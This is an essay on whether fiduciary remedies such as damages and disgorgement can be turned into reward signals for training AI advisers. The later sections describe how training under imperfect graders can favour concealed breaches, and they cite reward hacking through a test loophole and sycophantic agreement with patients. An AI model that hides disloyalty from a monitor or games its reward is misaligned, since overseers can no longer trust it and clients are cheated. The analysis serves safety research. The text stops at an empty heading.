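# Why fiduciary enforcement through liability and disgorgement may not translate into a training signal for AI

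## What fiduciary duties are, how courts enforce them, and what a training signal is

A fiduciary has discretionary power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Trustees, guardians, company directors and lawyers are the standard examples. The person a fiduciary serves is called the principal or, in a trust, the beneficiary. Courts enforce fiduciary duties mainly ex post, meaning that a judge reviews what the fiduciary has already done and orders a payment if there was a breach. Some researchers now propose using this body of law to train artificial intelligence systems that advise people or act for them. Whether that can work depends on how courts enforce duties and how training changes a model.

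Take an investment adviser who manages $100,000 for a retired client. The adviser puts the money into a fund that pays the adviser a $5,000 commission, and does not mention the commission. A similar fund with lower fees pays none. By the time the client notices, the account holds $2,000 less than it would have held in the cheaper fund. (The figures are only for illustration.)

Ordinary instructions would not have protected this client. Sitkoff (2014) explains in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* that the difficulty lies in discretion that the principal cannot easily observe. The client cannot specify in advance what the adviser should buy in all market conditions, and lacks the expertise to check the purchases afterwards. Results are a poor guide, since a fund can fall because the adviser chose badly or because the whole market fell. Tying pay to results only partly solves the problem.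 In Sitkoff's example, an estate agent on a 5 per cent commission has no reason to do $100 worth of extra work to raise a sale price by $1,000, because the agent would collect only $50 of the increase.

Courts may impose fiduciary duties even on people outside the standard list when they find this kind of dependence. In *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), which Sitkoff discusses, a US federal appeals court treated an investment adviser as a fiduciary, though it noted that investment advisers are not automatically fiduciaries. He had presented himself as expert and trustworthy, and the client had relied on him without being able to monitor his work.

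### Loyalty and care

The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to act for the principal and not to profit from the position without informed consent. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023), a conference draft, divides this duty into narrower rules, including one against conflicts of interest and one against keeping the profits of a conflicted transaction. The adviser has broken both. Informed consent could have cured the problem, but the adviser would have had to disclose the material facts, meaning those that would reasonably affect the client's judgment. These include at least the commission and probably the cheaper fund. Sitkoff adds that even with consent, a fiduciary must act in good faith and deal fairly.

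The duty of care, which trust lawyers call prudence, requires acting with the skill and diligence of a reasonable person in that role. An adviser who took no commission but bought the expensive fund out of ignorance might be loyal and still breach this duty. Boine quotes the Supreme Court of Wisconsin on the difference between disloyalty and negligence. A lawyer is disloyal if they sign a contract with a client without fully disclosing that the lawyer stands to gain and the client may lose. Drafting a will so carelessly that the client misses a tax saving is negligence.

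Loyalty and care are both standards, meaning that a court settles their detailed content when it applies them to a case. On Sitkoff's account, the court asks what the two sides would have agreed to if they had considered the situation beforehand. Courts and legislatures have also developed more specific rules for recurring situations. For investment advice, *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) lists best execution of the client's instructions, the prudent investor rule (which ties investment decisions to modern portfolio theory) and the keeping of books and records. If an adviser finds a trick that none of these rules covers, the client can still invoke the general duties.

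### From the breach to the next client

Enforcement runs through seven steps, and a case can stop at most of them.

1. Breach. The adviser buys the fund and keeps quiet about the commission.
2. Discovery. The client finds out, perhaps from a fee statement years later, perhaps never.
3. Suit. The client decides that a claim is worth its cost and brings it.
4. Fact-finding. The court establishes what happened: what the adviser received, knew and disclosed.
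5. Application of the standard. The court decides whether those facts amount to disloyalty or to a lack of care.
6. Remedy. The client can choose damages, a payment measured by the principal's loss ($2,000), or disgorgement, an order to hand over the gain made from the position, whether or not the principal lost anything ($5,000).
7. Effect on later conduct. The adviser treats the next client differently, and so do other advisers who hear of the judgment.

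The probability of liability, p, is the chance that someone discovers a breach, sues over it and obtains an order to pay. A threatened payment deters the adviser only in proportion to p.

People adjust their conduct in response to liability without anybody having to arrange it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a person knows the law, acts, bears the consequence and adjusts, and also adjusts in response to what has happened to others. One judgment against one adviser can therefore change the conduct of advisers the court has never heard of. Sitkoff regards this as the main purpose of fiduciary law. He argues that, stripped of the moral language judges often use, the fiduciary obligation is a deterrent, because the fiduciary serves the principal under threat of liability.

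Enforcement also matters to whether a fiduciary relationship exists at all. In *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), the trust document put the trustees' decisions beyond review by any court. The Delaware Supreme Court reviewed them anyway, reasoning that a trust without a legally binding obligation is a trust in name only. On that view, even if training made a model behave loyally in every conversation, the model would not be a fiduciary unless its users could hold someone to account for its conduct, and training cannot give them a legal claim.

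### What training does to a model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them.

One way to do this is with labelled examples. A developer collects cases and gives each a label, such as "breach" or "no breach". The model processes the facts of the adviser's case and outputs a probability of breach, say 40 per cent. The label is "breach", so the training program calculates which way to move each weight to raise that probability, and moves them all slightly. After thousands of cases, the model should label new ones fairly well, provided they resemble the old ones. But it learns whatever features happen to separate the two groups. Boine describes an image classifier trained on photographs of skin lesions, where most of the tumours appeared next to a ruler. The classifier became more likely to call a lesion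 cancerous if there was a ruler in the picture.

Reinforcement learning does not require a correct answer in advance. The model acts, and a grader scores what it did. The grader can be a person, another model or, for some tasks such as mathematics and programming, an automatic check. The score is a number called the reward, and it determines how training changes the model's policy. The policy is the rule, held in the model's weights, for choosing actions in each situation.

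Suppose a model plays the adviser in practice conversations and recommends the commission fund in 60 out of 100. The grader gives −1 for each of these and +1 for each recommendation of the cheaper fund, so the average reward is −0.2. In a simple version of the method, training changes each weight in proportion to how far the reward was above or below the average, multiplied by how strongly that weight affects the probability of the action just taken. Recommending the commission fund becomes less likely because its reward is 0.8 below the average, and recommending the cheaper fund, at 1.2 above, becomes more likely. In the next round the model might recommend the commission fund 55 times, and after many rounds hardly ever.

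The "reward" is a number that the training program uses only to change the model's weights. The word is misleading because nobody pays the model anything, and the process works even if the model has no information about the score.

A model generalises from a run of such scores, and it may generalise wrongly. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this to house-training a puppy, which may learn only that the living room is off limits. An adviser model given low scores for recommending funds that pay hidden commissions might likewise stop recommending those funds but keep steering clients towards its developer's own products. In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) repeat a story they heard at a conference in 2014 and had not seen in print. Engineers were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle, and whenever it strayed outside, someone switched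 it off and carried it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle when it was near the edge, because that was the quickest way to the middle. Whether or not the story is accurate, training acts on everything that affects the score, including things the engineers did not think of as part of the lesson.

The same problem can affect consent. Benthall and Shekman point out that a system trained to maximise clicks on advertisements can learn to show users an interface that gets them to consent without being informed, even if no designer intended this.

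### Two proposals and an indirect route

Discussions of law in AI training often fail to distinguish two proposals. One, law as incentive, turns the legal sanction into a penalty in the model's reward. Lemley and Casey argue that sanctions will deter robots only to the extent that someone modifies the robots' algorithms to include sanctions when weighing risk and reward. The developer of the adviser model would subtract the damages, or the forfeited commission, from the model's score for making the sale. The model could still recommend the commission fund if the sale scored highly enough. Lemley and Casey accept this, writing that a negative weight in a decision algorithm works like a liability rule, under which a person may break the rule and pay.

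The other proposal, law as information, turns court opinions into training examples. In the adviser's case, the facts are the input and the court's finding of disloyalty is the label. John Nay, who works on law and AI, has proposed a dataset of this kind. The size of the order doesn't affect the label, so a $2,000 judgment and a $2 million judgment for the same concealment are labeled the same way.

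Both proposals draw on the same judgments, which is probably why people confuse them, but one can fail when the other doesn't. If the penalty is too small, the model may recognize disloyalty accurately and still commit it. A model trained on bad labels may avoid everything it classes as disloyal and still cheat the client. The proposals can also be partly combined. A developer can train a classifier on court opinions and then use it to grade a second model. The second model then learns from a reward that reflects the court's finding of breach, not the sum it ordered.

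Benthall and Shekman apply fiduciary law at an earlier stage, as a guide to designing the system. The designer identifies the setting, the principals and their best interests, then builds the system to pursue those interests with appropriate care. This approach also uses law as information, but it does not depend on feeding court opinions to a model.

In the indirect route, the company is held liable and changes the model's training to avoid paying again. Casey's *Amoral Machines* (2017) made an early case for focusing on the legal incentives of the profit-maximising firms behind robots instead of the robots' morality. Boine's example, which is close to the adviser's, is a digital therapist that recommends a paid meditation app from its own maker. She argues that the company should disclose the conflict and pass to the patient any profits it makes by exploiting the service. Such a payment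 does not alter the therapist's weights, so someone at the company has to trace the bad recommendation to something in the training and change it.

Blycha and colleagues doubt that this happens reliably. They write that developers do not systematically retrain models on the legal consequences of their actions in use, and that a sanction after the event has "no demonstrated effect" on an AI agent's next act. They are arguing for their own registration and contract system, and they describe this missing feedback mainly as an illustration. Still, they identify a real difference from the human case, in which the adviser who pays the $5,000 also meets the next client. When a model gives the advice, the company pays instead.

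### Deterring and training

Liability deters an adviser only if the adviser knows that a court might order repayment, thinks it likely enough to matter, and minds the loss. Training changes an agent's dispositions without requiring it to foresee a sanction or care about one. The model in the practice conversations had no bank account and no idea of a court, but training still changed its recommendations. *Liability for Robots*, an analysis of how to regulate decision-making machines, starts from the premise that robots are "insensitive to threats of legal liability". Even if that premise is right, training can still change how a model behaves.

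Training seems better than deterrence in some respects. A deterred adviser may still want the commission, and may take it once the chance of discovery falls far enough. Successful training removes the inclination, so the model recommends the cheaper fund whether or not anyone will check. But deterrence adapts faster. If Parliament doubles a penalty, an adviser can change course the same morning, before committing any breach, while a trained model keeps its policy until someone retrains it or gives it new instructions.

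The two mechanisms do not divide neatly between people and machines. Lemley and Casey borrow the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares only about the material consequences of breaking the law, and observe that many real people instead obey because they think they ought to. Most advisers who disclose their commissions have presumably never estimated p. Their professional upbringing has shaped them in a way that resembles training more than a threat.

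Arbel and colleagues, by contrast, argue that capable AI agents already adjust to costs and obstacles while pursuing a goal, and will adjust to legal sanctions in the same way, even without training on them. They say this will happen if the sanctions help or hinder the goal and the agent learns of them while it is operating. Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which language models respond to changing legal payoffs. It is some evidence that models respond to sanctions they are shown, but weaker evidence that they would respond to real lawsuits. The researchers also do not claim that existing law is enough. They want AI agents to run legal entities that own property, so that a court has something to take. The adviser model has no such property, and its conversation with the client may have ended years before the client finds the commission.

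## How damages and disgorgement deter a human fiduciary

Economic accounts of fiduciary remedies assume that a fiduciary weighs the gain from a breach against what a court is likely to take back. Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman set out an influential version in *The Fiduciary Relationship* (1991). Kelly (2022), in *On Disgorgement and Punitive Damages in Trust Law*, built on their work by calculating how large awards would have to be to deter a breach. The model uses only the fiduciary's gain, the principal's loss and the probability of liability, p.

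### If every breach led to an order to pay

Suppose a trustee rents a trust building to himself at a low rent without telling the beneficiary. The building is worth 100 more to him than the rent he pays. Another tenant would have paid 60 more than he does, so the beneficiary loses 60. Assume for now that p is 1, meaning that every breach ends in an order to pay.

If the court awards damages, the trustee pays 60 for the loss and keeps 40 of his profit, so he has a reason to do it again. If it orders disgorgement, he hands over the whole 100. If the loss were 150 instead, perhaps because his business also damaged the building, damages would leave him 50 worse off than if he had stayed loyal, so they would deter him by themselves. Disgorgement would still remove his profit, but it would leave the beneficiary 50 short.

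This is why it makes sense to let the principal choose the remedy. The Uniform Trust Code, which most US states have adopted, allows this, and Kelly argues that it is the best arrangement when liability is certain. A beneficiary will presumably pick the larger of the gain and the loss, so the fiduciary cannot profit from the breach. Picking the larger sum requires knowing both figures. Beneficiaries can often work out their own loss, but the evidence of the gain is usually in the fiduciary's accounts.

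Disgorgement alone leaves the trustee no better or worse off for having breached. Kelly treats that as enough to remove the incentive to breach. In practice, legal costs and a damaged reputation would probably leave the trustee worse off.

Courts are more lenient with people who break ordinary contracts. If a supplier breaks a contract because someone else has offered more, the usual remedy is damages. Many economists approve of this kind of breach, which they call efficient breach, because if it is worth 100 to one side and costs the other 60, the two together are 40 better off. The trustee's lease fits that description. Kelly replies that whoever set up the trust chose the beneficiary to receive whatever the property yields, so the extra 40 belongs to the beneficiary, and a trustee who wants some of it has to ask for it.

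### How disgorgement encourages disclosure

The beneficiary may well agree. Suppose the trustee explains that he wants the building for himself and offers to pay 80 more in rent. The beneficiary then gets 20 more than another tenant would have paid, and the trustee is 20 better off than without the building. Any increase between 60 and 100 benefits them both.

Under disgorgement, the secret lease brings the trustee nothing, so asking is his only way to profit. If he owed only damages, he would have no reason to ask, because the secret lease would bring him 40, as much as he could hope to get by bargaining.

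Sitkoff says that one purpose of the rule against self-dealing is disclosure, which the rule achieves in combination with disgorgement. In a passage that Kelly quotes, he also calls disgorgement a "penalty default". A penalty default disadvantages the better-informed side unless the two sides agree otherwise, which gives that side a reason to reveal what it knows.

Some beneficiaries, such as children or people not yet born, cannot consent. The Uniform Trust Code sometimes allows a parent or another representative to consent on their behalf. A court may later have to determine whether consent was properly informed.

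### When the fiduciary may escape liability

The probability p that a trustee has to give up his profit is often well below 1, because many beneficiaries never discover the breach, and those who do may not sue or may fail to prove it. Suppose p is 0.4. Disgorgement then costs the trustee 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average, so he still gains an average of 60 from the secret lease.

If a breach gains the fiduciary G and he has a probability p of having to pay an award A, he nets G − pA on average. The breach stops being profitable when the award reaches G/p, which here is 100/0.4 = 250. The table shows the trustee's average result from a breach that gains him 100.

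| Award | Always liable (p = 1) | Liable 40% of the time (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for a loss of 60 | +40 | +76 |
| Damages for a loss of 150 | −50 | +40 |
| Disgorgement of 100 | 0 | +60 |
| Award of 250 | −150 | 0 |

The award of 250 is the gain multiplied by 2.5, the inverse of the probability of liability. In his abstract, Kelly calls the multiplier the inverse of the probability of escaping liability, but this is a slip, since his worked examples use a multiplier of four when the chance of liability is 25 per cent and five when it is 20 per cent. The multiplier in the abstract would give an award of 100/0.6, or about 167, and the trustee would still gain about 33 on average.

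Disgorgement deters less reliably than damages when the loss exceeds the gain. If the loss is 150 and the gain is 100, damages deter as long as p is above two-thirds, but an order to hand over exactly the gain leaves an expected profit at any p below 1. Cooter and Freedman, whom Kelly quotes, compare this to making thieves return what they stole whenever someone catches them, which would not stop a thief who faced no other consequence.

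A low chance of being caught, p, also weakens the trustee's incentive to disclose. With p at 0.4, he can expect to net 60 from the secret lease, while the most he could get by asking the beneficiary is 40. Asking can be more profitable only if p is above 0.6, or above 0.8 if he expects to split the 40 evenly with the beneficiary. So a trustee may do better by keeping quiet even when he will probably be caught.

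Courts rarely use a multiplier. The English courts of equity, which developed fiduciary law, did not award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the loss. Some American courts now award them for breaches they consider "egregious". Kelly thinks this is the wrong test, because an ordinary breach may be much harder to detect than an outrageous one. He thinks the multiplier should depend on the chance of escape. He would also allow "punitive disgorgement", which would produce the award of 250, but he acknowledges that this would be a new remedy.

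One objection to larger awards is that people might refuse to serve as trustees, since a trustee who had no chance of escaping would lose 150 if a court imposed 250. Kelly is not very worried about this, partly because trustees can resign. Kelly also cites a different objection from Samuel Bray, another American legal scholar, who argues that punitive damages would deter cautious trustees more, though they need it least, and would deter less those who take risks and expect others to bear the cost.

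Cooter and Freedman argue that courts also deal with the problem by making disloyalty easier to prove. The person who sues normally has to prove the breach, but in cases of self-dealing, courts presume disloyalty. In trust law, the trustee often cannot rebut the presumption even by showing that the deal was fair. If the presumption raised p from 0.4 to 0.8, the award needed to deter our trustee would fall from 250 to 125. But it only helps beneficiaries who have found out about the deal.

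Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel had reservations in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), the other classic economic treatment. One was that fiduciaries need some reward for finding opportunities.

A trustee who breaches the duty of care often gains nothing from the breach, so there is nothing to disgorge and damages are the usual remedy. Kelly, following Easterbrook and Fischel, thinks courts find carelessness harder to detect than self-dealing. This would lower p and strengthen the case for a multiplier. But damages far above the loss might make trustees too cautious. They might, for example, put everything into safe investments that hardly grow.

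### Do fiduciaries make this calculation?

In *Do Constructive Trusts Deter Disloyalty?*, Hicks (2018) doubts that fiduciaries usually know what a court would order or weigh it as the model requires. A constructive trust is a stronger form of disgorgement, in which the court treats the gain as the principal's property. In *FHR European Ventures* (2014), the UK Supreme Court ruled that an agent holds a secret commission on constructive trust for the principal. If the agent invests the commission and the investment doubles in value, the principal can claim the whole investment.

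Judges have defended this remedy as a stronger deterrent. Drawing on behavioural research, Hicks argues that fiduciaries are unlikely to know its finer points and tend to underestimate the risk of being caught. He accepts that they can be expected to know the basic rule that they must give up disloyal gains. His argument therefore counts mainly against fine-tuning the remedy, and less against disgorgement as such.

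But if fiduciaries underestimate the risk, every remedy deters them less, because they respond to the probability they believe in. If the real p is 0.4 and the trustee thinks it is 0.1, he expects an award of 250 to cost him only 25 on average. It would take an award of 1,000 to stop him.

There is also evidence that trustees respond to law. Kelly cites research by Max Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, who found that trustees moved money from government bonds into shares after American states adopted the prudent investor rule. The data included reports of trust assets held by banks, which presumably follow legal changes more closely than someone looking after a relative's money. More importantly, the rule changed what trustees were supposed to do and was not aimed at the size of the penalty, so the finding is better evidence that trustees follow legal guidance than that they calculate expected awards.

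### Why the award does not measure wrongdoing

Suppose two trustees conceal the same kind of lease. The first makes a profit of 100, and the second makes 10,000 because the neighbourhood became fashionable. Their conduct is the same, but the second has to hand over a hundred times as much. In the strictest cases, courts order even fiduciaries who acted honestly to give up their profits.

*Keech v Sandford* (1726) is the classic English example. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, and the trustee took a new lease for himself. Although the child could not have had the lease anyway and the court did not find fraud, the Lord Chancellor ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and account for the profits. He reasoned that few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries if trustees could take them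 for themselves whenever a landlord refused.

In *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned part of a struggling company. He and one of the beneficiaries bought most of the other shares with their own money and turned the company round, making a large profit for themselves and for the trust. They had used information and opportunities that came to them while acting for the trust, and had not obtained fully informed consent. The House of Lords made them give up their profits, though it allowed them generous payment for their work. Hicks treats the case as one of good faith and notes that a theory of punishment cannot explain the result, since punishment should be proportionate to the wrong.

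The UK Supreme Court had the chance to soften this rule in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025). Three men owed fiduciary duties to businesses that provided asset recovery services. While still in their positions, they obtained for themselves the work of recovering assets for the family of a dead Georgian billionaire, then resigned and did it for their own profit. They argued that fiduciaries should be able to keep whatever they would have earned without the breach.

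All seven judges dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs, writing for four of them, held that a fiduciary cannot keep a profit by arguing that he would have made it anyway. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note on the case in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, explains that this strictness encourages fiduciaries to disclose the opportunity and obtain consent, because it is not enough that the principal would have agreed. The three men would have lost even under the test they proposed, because the trial judge had found that they would not have made the profits without the breach.

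The published figures for the case don't quite match. Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), a barristers' summary, puts the profits at around $170 million and says the men had to hand over all but a 25 per cent allowance for their work. They would then have handed over about $127.5 million. Taylor Wessing's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), a law firm's summary, says they had to pay $134 million, which, with the same allowance, would imply profits of nearly $179 million.

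Either way, the sum reflects how profitable the work was much more than how badly the men behaved. The fiduciaries in *Boardman* were honest, unlike those in *Rukhadze*, but the courts made the same basic order in both cases.

The allowance is the part of the calculation that blame could most easily change. Lord Burrows thought that courts should not ordinarily grant one for a deliberate or cynical breach. But the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether the men deserved their 25 per cent, and *Accounting for Profits* argues that the basis for such allowances remains unclear. Someone who compared only the final sums could not tell which fiduciaries were dishonest.

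Disgorgement doesn't depend on a loss either. On 4 June 2026, the US Supreme Court settled a disagreement among lower courts on this point in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Sripetch had taken part in fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 companies with very cheap shares. In some of them, he and others acquired shares, promoted them until the price rose and then sold. The regulator sought more than $4.1 million, and he objected that it had no evidence that investors had lost money. The court held unanimously that the regulator didn't need such evidence.

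In a securities fraud case, the US Supreme Court based its reasoning on general principles of equity. One of its examples was a Kentucky man who showed tourists round a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no way into the cave and lost nothing, but a court still awarded him a third of the profits.

According to the same decision, traditional principles allow the remedy only when the defendant has interfered with a legally protected interest of the victim, and they limit it to net profits because equity does not impose penalties. Under these principles, a court could order our trustee to hand over 100, but not 250.

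### Rival explanations of disgorgement

Deterrence explains much of this, including why courts take gains that cost the principal nothing and why they reject a fiduciary's argument that he would have made the money anyway. One of the Court of Appeal judges in *Boardman* said that the remedy "contains a penal element calculated to deter". But if deterrence is the only purpose, the usual award is too small, because it does not account for the fiduciaries who get away with a breach.

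Easterbrook and Fischel see disgorgement as a way of getting the two sides to agree explicitly. They think it works best when the right course is hard to specify in advance, when courts are bad at valuing things, and when the two sides can negotiate easily once the opportunity has come up. These conditions fit a trustee who wants to rent a particular building from an adult beneficiary better than they fit *Keech*, where the beneficiary was a child and could not negotiate. They also deny that this reasoning is specific to fiduciaries, and would apply it to other relationships in which it is hard to write a complete contract in advance.

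On another view, which *Accounting for Profits* associates with Lionel Smith's *The Law of Loyalty* (2023), handing over the profit is one of the fiduciary's duties. Lawyers call it a primary duty, meaning that it does not arise from the breach of another duty. It resembles the duty to repay a loan. A court that orders a borrower to repay is making them do what they should already have done, not punishing them for borrowing.

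On this view, the honest fiduciaries in *Boardman* owed the profits because of how they had made them, and the court did not have to blame them. It also makes sense that courts don't multiply the award, just as they don't order a borrower who owes 100 to pay 250 because other borrowers have disappeared.

Lord Briggs took a similar view in *Rukhadze*. He said that the obligation to account is not just a remedy for breaking some other duty, although he also thought that the profit rule serves to deter. Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows disagreed and treated the obligation as a response to a wrong, so on their view the breach must have some causal link to the profit. Lord Leggatt also pointed out that an allowance is hard to reconcile with a primary duty, since a borrower does not get to keep a quarter of the loan for investing it skilfully.

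These theories suggest different ways to train an AI. If disgorgement is a deterrent, a developer would try to reproduce the threat, for instance by adding a penalty to the model's reward. If its purpose is to bring about an agreement, the developer would train the model to disclose a conflict and ask before acting. If it enforces a duty to account, there is no penalty to reproduce, and the developer could instead train the model to hand over its gains. For example, an adviser model could identify any commission connected with its advice, report it to the client and credit it to the client's account.

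That last behaviour would be fairly easy to check. A grader could compare the commissions received with the amounts credited, without deciding whether the model had been disloyal or estimating the chance that a client would sue. Deciding which gains count would be harder. A commission on a recommended fund clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a fee does when it comes from a customer whom the company first met through its advisory service and might have found anyway. A similar question divided the judges in *Rukhadze*. The company would also have to give the model a way to move the money, since the commission would normally be paid to the company.

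## What happens when the court's sanction is written into a reward function

A developer who wants to reproduce a court's threat in training can subtract the sanction from the model's reward. Suppose the adviser model scores g = 1 in a practice conversation when it recommends the commission fund without mentioning the commission, and 0 when it recommends the cheaper fund. A grader takes the place of the court. When it catches a disloyal recommendation, it removes the gain, as disgorgement would, and the model scores 0. If the grader catches a breach with probability p, a disloyal recommendation scores (1 − p)g on average.

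Even a perfect grader (p = 1) does not make this model loyal, because both recommendations then score 0. No score is above or below the average, so a model that starts out recommending the commission fund in 60 of 100 conversations will keep doing so at that rate. A trustee in the same position would still have to worry about legal costs and his reputation, but a reward function includes neither unless the developer adds them.

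When p, the probability of detection, is below 1, disloyalty still produces a gain on average, as it did for the trustee. Each round of training therefore makes the model more likely to select the commission fund, even though the grader takes back every gain it finds.

The developer can go further than disgorgement and give a caught breach a negative score, −N. Disloyalty then earns (1 − p)g − pN on average, which is below zero when

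N > g(1 − p)/p.

The net penalty N must therefore be more than 1 if p is 0.5, more than 9 if p is 0.1 and more than 99 if p is 0.01. The total sanction, including the lost gain, must exceed g/p, which is Kelly's multiplier for trustees.

### Paying for loyalty

Another solution is to reward the loyal action. If the cheaper fund scores h instead of 0, disgorgement alone is enough whenever (1 − p)g is less than h. With h at 0.5, the grader must catch just over half of all breaches. If the loyal action earns the same reward as an undetected breach, any p above zero is enough.

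In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed a set of tests, but a loophole let it collect the 3 points without solving the problem. They calculated that, with a simulated grader that was right 90 per cent of the time, cheating would earn 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Cheating would earn 0.8 if the grader took away exactly the 3 points each time it caught a cheat, so the penalty works like disgorgement. Cheating is the worse choice here only because honest attempts succeed often enough, about 35 per cent of the time.

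The experiments also varied the difficulty of the problems. The model could initially solve 20 per cent of the hard set and 49 per cent of an easier one. Without a grader to catch cheating, every training run on the hard set ended with the model cheating, compared with 60 per cent of runs on the easier set. Honest solutions earned reward more often on the easier set, which probably explains most of the difference.

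### What the model gains

The adviser model never receives the $5,000 commission, so disgorgement would mean removing whatever reward it got because the breach was wrongly scored as a success.

If the developer rewards sales, the gain is the reward for the sale. The gain is harder to measure if the developer rewards client satisfaction. A client who doesn't know about the commission may give the advice five stars, and the developer would have to estimate the rating that client would have given had they known. The court's $5,000 figure helps little with this estimate because there is no fixed rate for converting dollars into stars.

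Wong and colleagues built a medical task in which the gain is easy to identify. Patients asked questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for matching a physician's answer, but it also earned 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong, and disgorgement would remove that half point. The half point was enough to teach the model to agree with patients, even though a correct answer earned twice as much.

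The developer also has to remove the gain before the training program uses the score. A court can order a trustee to give up a profit made ten years ago. But once a score of 1 has changed a model's weights, the model is more likely to repeat the breach, and subtracting 1 from a later score does not reverse the change. The developer then has to go back to an earlier copy of the model or train the behaviour out.

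Wong and colleagues tested something close to disgorgement before the update by dropping flagged answers from training, so the model learned nothing from a caught breach. In the programming task this did not stop the cheating, as one would expect when cheats that the grader misses still earn full marks. In the medical task it worked much better when combined with easier questions and a grader set to flag more answers. Sycophantic answers then fell to about the rate of a model trained without the half point for agreeing.

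### When the model's conduct changes p

So far p has been fixed, but both a fiduciary and a model can influence it. Suppose the total sanction is 10 and the adviser model can breach openly or conceal the breach. The grader catches an open breach half the time, for an average score of 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. It catches a concealed breach only 5 per cent of the time, for an average of 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Loyalty scores 0. A concealed breach has the highest average score, so training will select it if the model tries it often enough.

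At first, the training may seem to be working. If the model is loyal in 40 conversations out of 100, breaches openly in 50 and conceals a breach in 10, its average score is −1.95. Loyalty and concealment both score above that, so both become more common while open breaches decline, and a developer who counted caught breaches would see steady progress. Later, the model might be loyal in 80 conversations and conceal a breach in 20. The average is now 0.1, and because loyalty scores below that and concealment above it, further training replaces loyal advice with concealed breaches.

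A larger sanction has two opposite effects, as these average scores for a breach show.

| Total sanction | Open (p = 0.5) | Concealed (p = 0.05) | Better concealed (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | −9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 40 | −19 | −1 | 0.6 |

Raising the sanction from 10 to 40 makes the breach with a 5 per cent chance of detection unprofitable, but it also widens the gap in expected penalty between that breach and an open one from 4.5 to 18. Each percentage point that the model takes off p, the chance of detection, raises its expected reward by 0.1 at the lower sanction and by 0.4 at the higher one. The larger sanction therefore rules out more breaches but increases what the model gains by hiding any breach it still commits. No finite sanction rules out every breach, because a breach remains profitable as long as p is below the gain g divided by the sanction.

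Human fiduciaries have the same incentive to conceal, but a trustee who responds to it knows that he is hiding something. Training can produce concealment without any such intention, because it reinforces whatever variations in the model's answers the grader fails to catch. But it cannot reinforce a variation that the model never produces, so a model that never happens to conceal anything during training may become loyal under the same sanction.

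### Rare penalties

The formula for N gives the right average, but a model is trained on samples. If p is 0.01, a batch with 64 disloyal conversations has about a 53 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 64) of containing no penalty. If a batch with no penalty also contains loyal conversations, training will move the model towards disloyalty, because nothing offsets the gain from it.

Over enough batches the occasional large penalties should make up for this, though it can take a long time. A sanction of 3 at p = 0.5 and a sanction of 150 at p = 0.01 both give a breach an average score of −0.5. The random error in the average falls to the size of the average after 9 breaches in the first case and about 890 in the second.

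Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, can prevent the large penalties from making up the difference at all. It generates several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the formula, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer has the same reward. This includes a group of disloyal answers that the grader missed, as well as a group in which perfect disgorgement produces a tie.

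Dividing by the standard deviation causes a less obvious problem. Take a group of 16 answers, half loyal and half disloyal. If the grader catches none of the disloyal ones, each disloyal answer gets an adjusted score of +1 and each loyal one gets −1. If the grader catches one and imposes an enormous penalty, the standard deviation becomes enormous too. The caught answer cannot score below about −3.9, and the other 15 get about +0.26 each, including the seven disloyal ones that escaped. Averaged over many such groups, no penalty would favour loyalty at a detection rate of p = 0.1, although any penalty above 9 would be enough under the simple formula. The grader would have to catch about 16 per cent of breaches for even an unlimited penalty to work.

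The exact threshold depends on the size and make-up of the group. A developer can avoid the problem by using a version of GRPO without the division, such as Dr. GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi mention. But a developer who copied the economists' formula into a standard training program could reward disloyalty without noticing.

### Late verdicts

Courts usually rule years after the breach. Suppose the adviser model conceals a commission and then makes 300 more decisions for the same client before a court rules against it. If the only signal is a score of −10 at the end, a simple training method makes all 301 decisions less likely, including the 300 that did no harm. Records from many clients reduce this credit assignment problem, because harmless decisions also occur in cases that end well, so the effects on them tend to cancel out. But this takes far more cases than scoring each decision separately.

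Many methods also give less weight to later rewards. If the weight falls by 1 per cent with each decision, a penalty that arrives 300 decisions later counts for about 5 per cent of its full value. A sanction of 10 is then worth 0.49 at the moment of the breach, less than the gain of 1. The developer can turn this discounting off, but long delays then make the signal noisier.

By the time of the verdict, the company may have replaced the model. The training calculation depends on how likely the model was to act as it did, and the new model may be much less likely to act that way or may breach differently. The old conversation is still useful as an example of what to avoid, especially if the court identifies in its opinion which act was the breach. The developer can then attach the penalty to that act, which it could not identify from the sum awarded alone.

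Developers could also score each decision as it is made, without waiting for a verdict. They already do this for mathematical reasoning, using models that grade each step. But these graders can be superficial. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers trained a model against one such grader, 43 per cent of the improvement in reward disappeared after the model's answers were reworded.

### Graders that make mistakes

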